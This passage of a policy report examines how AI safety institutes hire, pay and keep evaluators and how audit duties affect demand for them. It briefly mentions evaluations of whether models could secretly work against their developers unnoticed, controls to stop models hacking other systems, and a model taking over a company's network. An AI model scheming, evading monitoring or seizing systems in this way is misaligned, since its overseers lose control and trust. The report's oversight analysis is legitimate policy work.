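AISI advertises that many of its technical roles are open to people of nearly all nationalities, which Transformer suggests is one reason it grew faster than the AI Office. A Canadian or Indian researcher can apply for these roles but can't apply to the AI Office, even after living in Brussels for years. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, told Transformer that the pool of AI specialists with European nationality was very small, and that many had left for better-paid jobs in the United States or preferred cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

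Residence can matter as much as nationality. Applicants for Security Check, the British clearance that allows regular access to secret material, normally need to have lived in Britain for about five years. An engineer who has just moved from California might be allowed to join AISI but not to see the intelligence that shows which weapons tests matter. An institute that hires internationally needs enough unclassified work for these recruits and enough cleared staff to do the classified work.

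The order of the steps also affects how many candidates drop out. The EU's space agency tells candidates for one post to apply for clearance only after signing the contract, according to EUSPA's *PNT System and Ground Segment Evolution Project Manager* (2026). The recruit can then start on unclassified work. Both sides take some risk, because the clearance may never be granted, but this seems better than keeping 250 people waiting to start, as CISA did. Starting clearance during an internship, as CyberCorps does, has a similar advantage.

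Visas help a government recruit foreign specialists only if it is allowed to employ them. South Korea has fast routes for foreign AI specialists, and Britain's Global Talent visa lets recognised researchers work without a sponsoring employer. An American visa lets a foreign researcher work at a university or company, but not usually in the civil service. CAISI may still benefit from their work through a partner organisation. For the AI Office, the simplest reform would be to waive the citizenship rule for a few technical posts that don't involve secret material.

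Governments restrict the hiring of foreigners partly for security reasons. Evaluators see unreleased models and sometimes methods for getting around their safeguards, which a hostile state would like to have. But citizenship is a crude test of loyalty, and AISI has received pre-release access to models while employing people from many countries. Limiting what each employee can see is a more precise precaution than rejecting all foreign applicants.

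### Does faster hiring make favouritism easier?

Allowing officials to appoint people without open competition lets them favour their friends. This is a particular danger in AI safety because the field is small and interviewers often know the candidates. A public institute that relied on colleagues' recommendations, as much of the field does, could end up with staff from the same few companies and fellowships. Even if every recruit were excellent, the institute might then share the blind spots of the companies it tests.

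Britain's appointments by exception caused a political row in August 2024, when critics objected to the appointment of people with links to the Labour Party soon after it won the election. The regulator opened two reviews. It gave departments until the end of the following week to report their recent exceptions below the most senior grades and explain how they had approved them, according to Civil Service World's *Civil Service Commission launches rapid review of appointments by exception* (2024). The regulator was "largely satisfied" with what it found, and the number of exceptions in July and August was well below that of previous years, according to Civil Service World's *Appointments row* (2024).

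AISI's ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, had made three such appointments in August. It explained in its *Response* that many of its recent exceptions were technical staff for the institute. Political advisers and research engineers can enter government by the same legal route, so a scandal about an adviser could easily close that route to engineers.

After the review, departments tightened their procedures. According to the Civil Service Commission, two senior personnel officials at Companies House, which registers British companies, now have to confirm that each exception is justified and lasts no longer than necessary. These checks make abuse harder, but they also slow down hiring, which the exceptions were meant to speed up.

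Class approvals handle this trade-off better. The department and the regulator agree on the role and the interviews before anyone knows who will get the job, which makes it harder to design a post around a friend. The checks apply to the whole group, so they don't delay each recruit. The two-year limit reduces the damage from a bad appointment, and the public can see who got the most senior jobs.

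The published list includes names and job titles, but not how many people applied or whether the interviewers had worked with the person hired. It also leaves out everyone below Pay Band 2, which probably includes many of AISI's researchers. The most favourable account of the pilot comes from the regulator that helped design it.

Exceptions remain a small share of British civil service recruitment. Departments appointed 4,498 of 60,544 people by exception in 2024–25, according to the Civil Service Commission. That is 7.4%, up from 7.1% the year before. Breaches of the recruitment rules rose from 71 to 234, but this figure covers every kind of appointment, so it doesn't show that exceptions caused the rise.

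Ordinary competition also has biases. According to Markson (2025), in *Civil service appointments down by 38%*, 74% of those appointed in the competitions for senior British posts that the regulator's commissioners chaired were already civil servants. They may have been the best candidates, but insiders also know how to write the application. In the United States, OPM was criticized for asking applicants for career jobs how they would advance the president's executive orders. In pooled hiring, a question like that can affect who gets onto a list that many agencies use.

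The risk of favouritism therefore depends more on how an institute assesses candidates than on whether it uses an exception. A practical test, marked by an outside expert who doesn't see the names, would take a day or two and make it hard to favour a weak candidate. AISI could also publish the number of applicants for each post and the previous employers of its technical staff as a group, so that outsiders could check whether it is recruiting widely. This would not lengthen the application process.

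## Pay, turnover and keeping researchers

A safety institute grows only if it hires more researchers than it loses. How many it keeps depends partly on pay, and governments pay AI specialists much less than companies do.

### What the jobs pay

These are yearly salaries before tax, from 2026 unless marked otherwise:

| Employer | Post | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing Institute | AI security research | £45,505–£51,465 |
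| AISI | Technical staff | £65,000–£145,000 |
| EU AI Office | Posts advertised in 2025 | $55,000–$120,000, with little tax |
| CAISI | Research scientist | $121,785–$197,200 |
| US government | Senior scientific posts | Up to $228,000 |
| AI companies | Median software engineer | Over $500,000 |
| AI companies | Highly paid technical staff | $1 million or more |

The CAISI range comes from NIST's *AI Research Scientist, Applied Systems* (2026), and the limit for senior scientific posts comes from OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-SL/ST* (2026). The company median is less certain. It comes from the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, which argues for higher government pay and took the figure from Levels.fyi, a website where employees report their own pay.

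AISI's top salary is around $190,000 (at about $1.30 to the pound), slightly less than CAISI's. An engineer earning either salary could make more than two and a half times as much in a job with median pay at an AI company.

AISI pays well for a public employer, though. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advertised a job in a government-backed AI security laboratory for less than AISI pays its most junior technical staff. The institute pays more for some other work, including £96,000 to £115,000 for a permanent post in fundamental AI research. AISI's pay lets it attract people from universities and other public bodies quite easily, but this mostly moves experts around rather than adding new ones.

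The AI Office's salaries look worse than they are because its staff pay EU tax instead of national income tax. Someone on £145,000 in England keeps about £89,000, or roughly $116,000, after income tax and national insurance but before pension contributions. At an illustrative rate of 15% for EU taxes and levies, an AI Office employee on $120,000 would keep $102,000, so a gap of $70,000 before tax would shrink to less than $15,000. The Office's rigid pay scales may be a bigger disadvantage. An expert on EU staffing told Transformer that they leave little room to improve an offer for someone from the private sector.

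### How a pay supplement works

AISI pays its technical staff a base salary plus a "technical talent allowance". In 2025 it advertised its top grade, Level 7, at £145,000, of which £68,770 was base salary and £76,230 was the allowance. Level 6 had the same base salary, so the difference in pay came entirely from the allowance. Staff receive the allowance in their ordinary pay and can spend it however they like, according to AISI's *Careers* page.

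A government can pay an allowance like this without changing its general pay scale because the allowance is tied to specialist posts, so policy officials on the same base salary aren't entitled to it. If 1,000 officials shared that base salary, raising it by £76,230 for all of them would cost £76 million a year, plus higher pension contributions. Paying the allowance to 20 specialists would cost £1.5 million a year.

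But the allowance is worth less than the same amount of base salary, because AISI calculates its pension contribution (28.97%) on the base alone. At Level 7 the contribution was about £19,900, and it would have been £42,000 if the allowance had counted too.

A higher base salary doesn't necessarily mean higher total pay, either. By June 2026 the base at AISI's lowest technical grade was £4,130 higher than in the 2025 advert, according to AISI's *Research Engineer* (2026), but the allowance was lower by the same amount, so the total was still £65,000 to £75,000. The next grade up followed the same pattern. A new recruit would therefore get about £1,200 more in pension contributions but the same total pay, which was worth less after inflation. Existing staff may have done better, since the adverts show only what AISI offers newcomers.

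Allowances can also create awkward pay differences within a team. An institute also needs people to handle work such as recruitment and finance, and it has less to offer them. In spring 2026 AISI offered £81,000 to £117,800 for a deputy director to run recruitment, retention, finance and security. The leader of one research team gets £125,000 to £135,000, according to AISI's *Workstream Lead* advert. In July AISI was looking for someone to work on pay, allowances and retention for £44,620, about £20,000 less than its most junior engineers earn.

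American agencies can pay bonuses, but a ceiling on total pay often limits how much employees receive. According to the America First Policy Institute, an agency can pay a bonus of up to 25% of salary, or 50% with OPM's approval, as long as total pay stays within the highest rate on the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for top officials. That rate is $253,100, according to OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* (2026). A CAISI scientist on $197,200 who gets a 25% bonus receives $246,500. A 50% bonus would bring the total to $295,800, but the ceiling limits it to $253,100, only $6,600 more than the scientist would receive with the 25% bonus.

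Ordinary salaries have a lower cap. In NRC's *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW* (2026), which covers the Dallas area, the top three steps of the highest grade all pay $197,200, so an experienced employee can move up two steps without getting a raise.

OPM can let a few "critical" positions exceed the pay limits. The America First Policy Institute also wants to let each agency hire up to 20 AI experts outside the normal pay range, as the Pentagon already can with some specialists. This would suit a centre as small as CAISI, but without a bigger budget, higher pay would mean fewer staff. Paying 20 people $400,000 each would use $8 million of the centre's $10 million appropriation before overheads.

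### The arithmetic of turnover

The turnover rate is the share of an organisation's staff who leave in a year. It determines how much of an institute's recruitment goes into standing still:

next year's staff = this year's staff × (1 − turnover rate) + hires

If the number of staff stays the same, hires must equal staff × turnover rate. These are the results for an institute of 200 people, using illustrative rates:

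| Turnover rate | Average stay | Hires needed each year | Posts empty at any time, if each takes four months to fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6.7 years | 30 | 10 |
| 25% | 4 years | 50 | 17 |
| 50% | 2 years | 100 | 33 |

To grow from 200 to 250 people in a year with 25% turnover, the institute would have to hire 100 people, 50 to replace those who leave and 50 to grow. If it hired only 40 people a year and turnover stayed at 25%, it would gradually shrink to 160.

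Turnover also affects how experienced the team is. If everyone leaves after two years, half the staff are in their first year. AISI's Zero Energy cyber range took five months to design, build and secure, so someone who needs a few months to settle in might complete three projects like that before leaving. The team would also soon lose the people who remember why a test works as it does.

Fixed-term contracts set a minimum turnover rate even if nobody wants to leave. AISI's senior appointments under class approvals last two years, so turnover in those posts is 50% a year unless AISI can make people permanent. NIST advertised a CAISI research post that it could extend for up to four years without another competition, which implies turnover of at least 25% a year. The AI Office's six-year limit for contract staff implies about 17%. Fixed terms make it easier to appoint people quickly, but the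 institutes then have to replace everyone whose contract runs out.

No safety institute seems to publish its turnover rate, and AISI's headcounts are too inconsistent to calculate one. AISI's *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations* advert put the staff at around 250 in spring 2026, but the director's job notice gave approximately 200 about two months later.

In its July advert for the pay specialist, AISI called pay, reward and retention "top priorities" for its director and chief technical officer, and asked for "novel solutions". That could mean that many people were leaving, or that AISI wanted to prevent that.

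Raising everyone's pay is an expensive way to keep people. Suppose AISI gives 100 technical staff an extra £20,000 a year each, and their annual turnover falls from 25% to 15%. It would spend £2 million a year to prevent ten departures, or £200,000 per departure, because most of the money would go to people who would have stayed anyway. That might still be worth paying to keep a senior researcher who supervises five others. Raising pay only for people with a rival job offer would be cheaper, but it would encourage other staff to seek offers too.

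### Why people stay or leave

AISI has hired more than 100 technical staff at these salaries, so pay can't be the only thing that matters to safety researchers. The best evidence on what else matters to them comes from Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, who has written about both joining and leaving.

Irving, who had led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, writes in *Why I joined AISI* that he joined because he thought coordination on AI was important and had too few resources. He expected to give up technical research to advise on policy. Irving (2026) calls that expectation a "bad take" in *Reflections on AISI*. He still thinks some experiments are easiest inside a company, such as those that need full-scale training or complete access to a model's internals. But he found much more useful research to do outside companies than he had expected, and he says friction with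 the rest of government had in many ways decreased over time.

Irving left after about two years as a research leader because he wanted to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons. AISI offers only "occasional" remote work abroad, and a larger allowance would not have changed where his family's home was. His account is probably more favourable than the average leaver's, since he remains an adviser and encourages readers to apply for his old job.

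AISI has pre-release access to models from competing companies, so its researchers can compare them, which an engineer at one of those companies could seldom do. AISI also offers "ample compute".

AISI advertises opportunities to publish and freedom from "product pressure". CAISI's research job also included writing research publications, but ABC News reported a halt in publishing there, which gives anyone who took the job in order to publish a reason to leave.

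AISI's research engineers can earn up to £145,000, more than the advertised salary for leading a team, so a good engineer can earn more without giving up engineering. At CAISI, the higher of the two advertised grades requires experience of designing and leading research, but not of managing staff.

**Job security.** Public jobs used to be clearly more secure than company jobs. CAISI recruits may now face a one-year trial period, after which NIST must dismiss them unless it certifies in writing that keeping them "advances the public interest". If an official forgets to send the certificate, the scientist loses the job. The centre's frequent changes of leadership make this more worrying. Company jobs can be insecure too. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, and they warned that the dismissals could discourage colleagues from raising concerns or working with independent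 experts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (2026).

Concern about AI risk can lead people to leave AI companies. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 because he feared that AI could cause human extinction (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #81*). Such people might be easier for a government to recruit, but they might also want to campaign or leave the field.

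Working on these risks every day can also wear people down. ETNews's *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가* (2026), a Korean article about a *Financial Times* report, describes staff at AISI taking leave because of psychological strain. The cases are too few to show how common this is. But staff on leave can't run tests, so preventing burnout adds to an institute's capacity much as hiring does.

### Where people go

Irving left to start an alignment non-profit called Resolution. Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau of AISI's alignment team are among its founders, and more of the team planned to join. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and to raise an initial $100 million to $150 million. The three are a small fraction of AISI's 200 staff, but their departure matters more than that because they led a small specialist team.

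The founders give two reasons for not joining an AI company. They might need to "yell" if they find that alignment is harder than people hope, which is easier from outside, and they think safety research at the companies has narrowed to too few approaches. Higher government pay wouldn't have addressed either reason, but a sufficiently independent public institute might have.

Others have left AISI for different reasons, or without publicly giving a reason. Nitarshan Rajkumar, who helped create it, left the civil service in August 2024 after two years, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). Peter Wallich now runs programmes and mentors safety researchers at the Constellation Institute, an American non-profit, according to GovInsider. People have also moved in both directions between AISI and the AI Office, including Friederike Grosse-Holz, who left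 AISI for the Office.

Irving, Holness-Tofts, Pfau and Wallich all left AISI for non-profits and still work on AI safety, which shows that a government can lose researchers without reducing the number in the field. In some cases the public still benefits from their work, though ministers can no longer ask them to test a new model at short notice. These moves don't show that companies rarely hire from AISI, because an engineer who takes a company job may not announce it.

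Resolution could also make the shortage of supervisors worse. It plans to hire experienced researchers and, for now, not to train people who need much mentoring. Its founders acknowledge that this could reduce opportunities for newcomers. If a senior researcher moves from a team that trains juniors to one that doesn't, the field stays the same size that year but may train fewer new researchers the next.

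### Is movement between government and companies a problem?

Critics say that staff moving from government to AI companies creates the same conflict of interest as secondments from those companies, because evaluators who hope to work for Anthropic or OpenAI next may judge its models leniently. They may not notice the bias, since a result near a threshold usually leaves room for judgement. The government also pays to train people in classified risks, then loses them to employers that can pay several times as much.

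Defenders reply that governments get much of their expertise this way. Irving could help design AISI's research because he had spent years inside AI companies. People who move from government to industry can teach a company's engineers how outside tests work and what officials need to know. If researchers could not return to industry, many would never leave it, and the government would have to rely on people who had never helped build a frontier model.

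The disagreement is partly about what kind of knowledge departing staff take with them. A method for running fair tests is useful everywhere, and AISI already gives away its testing software. But a former evaluator may also know the questions in an unpublished test, which would let a company train its model to pass, or the weaknesses in a competitor's unreleased model. An institute can limit this damage without stopping anyone from changing jobs if it changes secret tests when someone leaves and restricts each employee's access to company data.

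As with secondments, the case for movement is strongest when people train colleagues before they leave.

### Cooling-off periods and shares

A cooling-off period is a set time after an official leaves public service during which the law restricts what they can do. Some rules stop former officials from lobbying their old colleagues, and stricter ones delay when they can start a new job.

American criminal law takes the first approach. For a year after leaving, certain senior employees may not contact their former agency on someone else's behalf to influence its decisions. They can still work for an AI company. Outside the top political posts, the rule generally applies to people whose basic pay is at least 86.5% of Level II of the Executive Schedule. OPM lists Level II at $228,000 for 2026, so the threshold is $197,220.

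That threshold is $20 above the ordinary maximum salary, and the part of a salary that reflects local pay levels doesn't count towards it, so CAISI's research scientists normally fall below it. A scientist in a special senior post on $228,000 would be above it. Raising pay to attract a leading researcher can therefore trigger a restriction that makes the job slightly less attractive. A separate ban, which applies at any salary, permanently stops former employees from representing others before the government in specific cases they handled.

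Depending on their grade and role, British civil servants may need approval for a new job for up to two years after they leave, and the government can impose conditions or a waiting period. EU officials must report new jobs for two years after leaving, and their institution can forbid a job that conflicts with its interests.

Waiting periods can be very expensive for AI specialists. Suppose a researcher earns $197,200 a year in government for two years, then has to wait six months without pay before starting a $500,000 company job. The wait costs the researcher $250,000 in lost salary, or 63% of their total government pay. A candidate who knows this may decide not to apply. The government could pay the researcher's old salary during the wait, which would cost it $98,600. A paid wait seems reasonable for the few people who have seen competitors' unreleased models. For everyone else, a ban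 on lobbying and on using confidential information would prevent most of the harm with little effect on recruitment.

Conflict-of-interest rules can also deter people from joining. The America First Policy Institute reports that AI experts are often reluctant to enter the US government because they would have to sell most of their shares in technology companies. Employees of private companies may struggle to find a buyer for their shares, and anyone who sells gives up future gains. CAISI's recruits must file a confidential financial disclosure within 30 days of starting and every year afterwards.

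A rule on shares is harder to relax than a waiting period, because an evaluator who owns part of a company profits directly when its model passes. Keeping the evaluator off that company's tests wouldn't solve the problem, since a competitor's bad result could also raise the value of the shares.

The America First Policy Institute proposes a reserve of technologists who would work for the government for up to 130 days a year and keep their private-sector jobs. This would give agencies access to people who would never give up a company salary. It could work well for modernising a tax system, but it is a poor way to staff model evaluations, because the reservists would have a reason to please their current employers.

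### Research on AI brain drain

Researchers have studied job moves among AI experts in general much more than among safety researchers. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) reports that almost 70% of new AI PhD graduates went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004, and that companies' hiring of AI professors had risen eightfold since 2006.

*Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (Gofman and Jin, 2024) tracked professors who left universities for industry between 2004 and 2018, and the AI companies that students from those universities founded. Students at affected universities started fewer companies and raised less money, especially when the departing professors had tenure or taught at top universities. Founding a company is different from doing safety research, and universities that lose professors may differ from others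 in ways that are hard to measure. Still, the result suggests that taking a senior researcher out of teaching harms students in ways that a headcount doesn't measure.

The *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, from the think tank MacroPolo, examined movement between countries among researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The share of them working in the United States fell from 59% in 2019 to 42% in 2022, while China's share rose from 11% to 28%. The figures cover only people who publish at one conference, so they leave out many engineers and much of the work that companies keep secret.

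A 2026 study from CSET's *Workforce* research programme examined how 550 winners of major science and technology awards, including the Nobel Prize and the Turing Award, came to be in the United States. Nearly half of the American recipients of the most prestigious awards are immigrants. Because the study covers only winners, it can't show how likely a newly arrived researcher is to do outstanding work. It does suggest that a country could lose some of its best researchers if it makes it hard for foreign researchers to stay.

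None of these studies separates people who test AI for dangers from people who build it, so a government can't use them to tell whether it is losing evaluators. It could find out by tracking its own evaluators. AISI has few enough technical staff that one official could record each year who left, why, what kind of employer they joined, and whether they still do safety work.

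## Company safety duties and the demand for auditors and evaluators

Governments can also create AI safety jobs outside the public sector by requiring AI companies to test their models, document the risks or submit to audits. The companies must then hire people for this work or pay outside firms to do it. The new jobs should attract students and engineers into the field, but training them takes time. Until they are ready, companies, auditors and safety institutes compete for the people who are already qualified.

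As a rough illustration, suppose that 200 people can do this work and a new law creates jobs for 350. If training programmes start producing 40 extra evaluators a year 18 months after the law takes effect, the shortage lasts more than five years (1.5 + 150 ÷ 40 = 5.25). Announcing the duty 18 months before it applies would cut this to under four years, because training could start before the vacancies open. Training can also produce too many people. In the 1970s the economist Richard Freeman described a cycle in American engineering in which high salaries attracted too many students, who then graduated into a worse job market.

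### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of checks. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have internal controls that monitor what the models can do and stop them from hacking other systems. A separate internal team checks that the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator checks them again, and an independent committee of the board oversees everyone involved.

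The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed on several with the administration. Each company will form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

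Four weeks is too short to train an evaluator, and even the three months between the signing and the deadline is only about as long as a MATS fellowship. The auditors will therefore be people who already do similar work or who have to learn it on the job.

The deadlines are also in an odd order, with the auditors due a month before the standards they are supposed to check. They could use that month to learn how the company works. They could also help write the standards, but they would later be judging their own work. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract and moving a few existing employees into a new team.

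The deadline probably adds few jobs at Anthropic, which was already working with outside evaluators, or at OpenAI, which signed agreements with four of them in November. The Accord may matter more at the other four companies, if they have worked less with outside evaluators. But the White House's list of commitments sets no minimum number of staff, so it will be hard to tell a serious effort from a token one.

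### Duties with legal force

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation and give information to the companies that build on their models. Developers of the most capable models must also reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect the models from theft, and evaluate them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

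The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, also creates work for outside evaluators. Signatories agree to use independent external evaluators for their riskiest models, with two main exceptions. A company can go without them if the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early enough and found nobody qualified. The second exception is reasonable because there may be nobody to hire, but when evaluators are scarce it lets companies comply without paying for any, which weakens the incentive to train more.

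South Korea relies on voluntary checks and certification of AI safety. Article 30 of its AI Basic Act lets the science minister support them, including by helping to train the people who do this work. Under the Act, companies with "high-impact" AI should try to get certified in advance, and public bodies should give preference to certified products. That preference could create steady work for certifiers if ministries buy a lot of AI. Most of that work would involve ordinary products such as medical or hiring software, so it would add few people who can test frontier models.

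American states have gone further than Congress. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) reports that Illinois passed a law in July 2026 under which auditors check whether companies keep their own promises. A bill in Massachusetts would require yearly audits and, roughly every four months, independent evaluations of catastrophic risk. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would have auditors judge whether the largest developers' safety practices are good enough, but it is unlikely to pass before the current Congress ends.

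In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legally requiring embedded evaluators, risk assessments and outside testing at frontier companies. The comparison with banks omits that bank supervisors work for the government. Amodei's September pledge would create jobs at private evaluators, whereas a law modelled on bank supervision would require the state to hire.

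### How many outside evaluators there are

No one seems to have published a count of the people who can evaluate a frontier model from outside the company that built it. The teams whose size is public are tiny. Irwin reports that six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, were to get employee-like access at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI's other assessors are METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models.

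Anthropic also uses SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. If METR, Apollo, Transluce, Goodfire, SecureBio and Faculty each have 15 to 40 people who could do a serious evaluation, the total is 90 to 240. The upper figure would be two-fifths of the technical safety workers in the September 2025 count, so the true number is probably nearer the lower one. The estimate leaves out people at universities and smaller firms, and the safety institutes' own staff.

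The demand could easily be as large. If each of the six Accord companies had a six-person team like Apollo's all year round, they would need 36 people. But Apollo is examining only whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. OpenAI has four assessors, and if each company had four teams the size of Apollo's, they would need 144 people. A law like the Massachusetts bill, with evaluations every four months, could keep most of them permanently busy.

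Some organisations that promote audits won't reduce the shortage directly. AVERI, a non-profit that Miles Brundage founded after leaving OpenAI, designs standards for audits, but Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that "We're not trying to be the auditors exactly." Fortune (2026) reports that AVERI wanted $13 million for 14 staff over two years, or about $464,000 per person per year. That is close to the $455,000 in IFP's cost model for CAISI, so outside experts may not be cheaper than public ones.

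Large consulting firms could add people faster. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation. Together that is at least $400 million a year, enough to pay for nearly 900 people at $455,000 each. Much of the money may go to computers and software, and neither company has promised to hire a specific number of people. But even a quarter of it could pay for about 220 evaluators, roughly the highest estimate of how many there are now.

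Experience with ordinary AI products doesn't necessarily prepare someone for this work. The consulting firm Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, complained that many existing evaluations measure only performance (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). They don't test, for example, how often a model creates security flaws in the software it writes.

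### What the evaluators are allowed to see and publish

Even a skilled evaluator can't do much with little access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught incidents that began much earlier in development. Apollo sells evaluations, so it benefits if companies accept this argument. But the argument is sound, because a model can cause damage inside a company before anyone outside can test it.

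Apollo will publish two reports on OpenAI. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. He adds that Goodfire's role looks like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Counting all four assessors as auditors therefore overstates the amount of independent checking.

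METR faced similar limits at Anthropic when it produced its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators could freely share their broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. This secrecy also makes it harder to train new evaluators.

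### How auditing becomes a profession

Financial auditors follow common accounting rules, pass examinations, and can lose their licence or be sued by clients, but almost none of this applies to AI evaluators. In September 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that there were still no standards for what evaluators inside companies should be able to see or how they should report it.

Shared standards have to come first, because candidates can't be tested on rules that don't exist yet. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss AVERI's proposal for "AI Assurance Levels", which range from basic transparency to checks strong enough to verify a treaty. The levels would help a buyer see whether an auditor had read some documents or investigated the whole company. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body similar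 to FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers on behalf of their industry. FINRA also sets exams for brokers and keeps a public register of who they are, so an AI version could test and register auditors as well as write test procedures.

The British government plans to build the profession gradually. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) proposes bringing industry and professional bodies together to write a voluntary code of ethics and a list of the skills AI auditors need, which would prepare the way for certifying or registering individuals later. This order makes sense because a certificate based on today's tests could be out of date by the time anyone earned it. Krywko argues in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. There is also an £11 million fund for new assurance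 methods. However, the plan covers all kinds of AI assurance, not just tests of frontier models.

Certification can also shrink a profession. American states gradually raised the education required for an accountant's licence to 150 credit hours, or about five years of university. *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality* (Barrios, 2022) found that fewer people entered the profession as a result, and that those who did were no better by the available measures. Most MATS alumni who answered its survey have no doctorate, so requiring AI auditors to have one would exclude many people who can already do the work. A practical test, such as finding the flaws in a deliberately bad evaluation, would be a better requirement.

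Supervised experience is probably the part of accountancy most worth copying. Chartered accountants in England and Wales need at least 450 days of it, usually at a firm that pays for their exams. Audit firms therefore train many of the people they need, including future supervisors. An AI audit law could require something similar by registering only firms that take on a minimum number of trainees.

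Liability gives auditors a reason to be careful, but it has to be proportionate. A non-profit with a few million dollars could not pay for the damage from a cyberattack by a model it had approved. If an honest mistake could bankrupt it, it might refuse frontier work, which would worsen the shortage of auditors. Limiting liability to negligence and capping the amount would still punish auditors who signed a report without doing the tests. Brundage told Fortune that insurers and investors could also push companies to hire auditors.

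Independence is difficult in such a small field. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists it among the things evaluators need, and rules out owning shares in the company they evaluate. But Curi reports that an Anthropic employee recently moved to METR, and that a lead investigator of an incident at OpenAI is married to someone who later joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR says it takes no funding from frontier companies. SE Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic because of METR staff's social ties.

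That may well be true, but strict rules would also exclude some of the few qualified people. A government could start with the rules that exclude the fewest, such as a ban on owning shares and a one-year ban on auditing a former employer, and tighten them once there are more evaluators.

### Do audit duties build the field or drain it?

Financial audit is a useful precedent. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, a 2002 American law required outside auditors to report on large companies' internal financial controls. The rule took effect in late 2004. A year later the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the same law had created to inspect auditors, reported that companies and auditors had had too little time and too few staff experienced in testing controls. These were established firms with tens of thousands of accountants and about two years to prepare,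 while the Accord's companies have had three months.

The PCAOB's first standard also led auditors to spend a lot of effort on checks that hardly mattered. The profession survived, and in 2007 the PCAOB replaced the standard with one that concentrates on the biggest risks. It could improve the rule because its inspectors had seen what was going wrong.

Even an established audit profession makes many mistakes. The PCAOB found that auditors lacked enough evidence for their opinion in 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Inspectors choose many audits that look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Without inspections, the public would have little idea that so many audits were inadequate. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raises this problem for the Accord by asking who audits the AI auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits, so it could gain from stricter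 rules on who may do them.

Supporters of audit duties can argue that public bodies benefit when more people work as auditors and evaluators. A young engineer who spends three years at an audit firm may later want to join AISI, and would need less training than a new graduate. Audits also produce information that a government would otherwise have to collect itself. Without a duty, the number of evaluators depends on donors and on what companies choose to pay for, and that funding could fall in a bad year.

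The opposing argument is that staff at AISI and CAISI already have the skills auditors want, and auditors funded by companies can pay them more. Accenture and Anthropic's planned $400 million a year is about five times AISI's whole budget. If auditors hired ten of AISI's technical staff, AISI would lose a tenth of its technical capacity just when it had many more audit reports to read. If it couldn't judge them properly, companies would soon learn that a weak audit is enough.

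Governments can limit the damage to public bodies by phasing in audit requirements. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer told Irwin that they were working on a bill with a transition period, in which the government would do some of the audits until there were enough private auditors. This would build public expertise first, though CAISI would need to be much larger. Governments could also begin with the few most capable models and add others each year as more evaluators qualify.

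Private auditors may never be enough for the most dangerous systems. Public bodies are closely involved in every stage of safety checks in aviation, while for radio equipment they mostly supervise private testers. The aviation approach seems a better fit for a model that can take over a company's network.

### Paying for public experts with a levy

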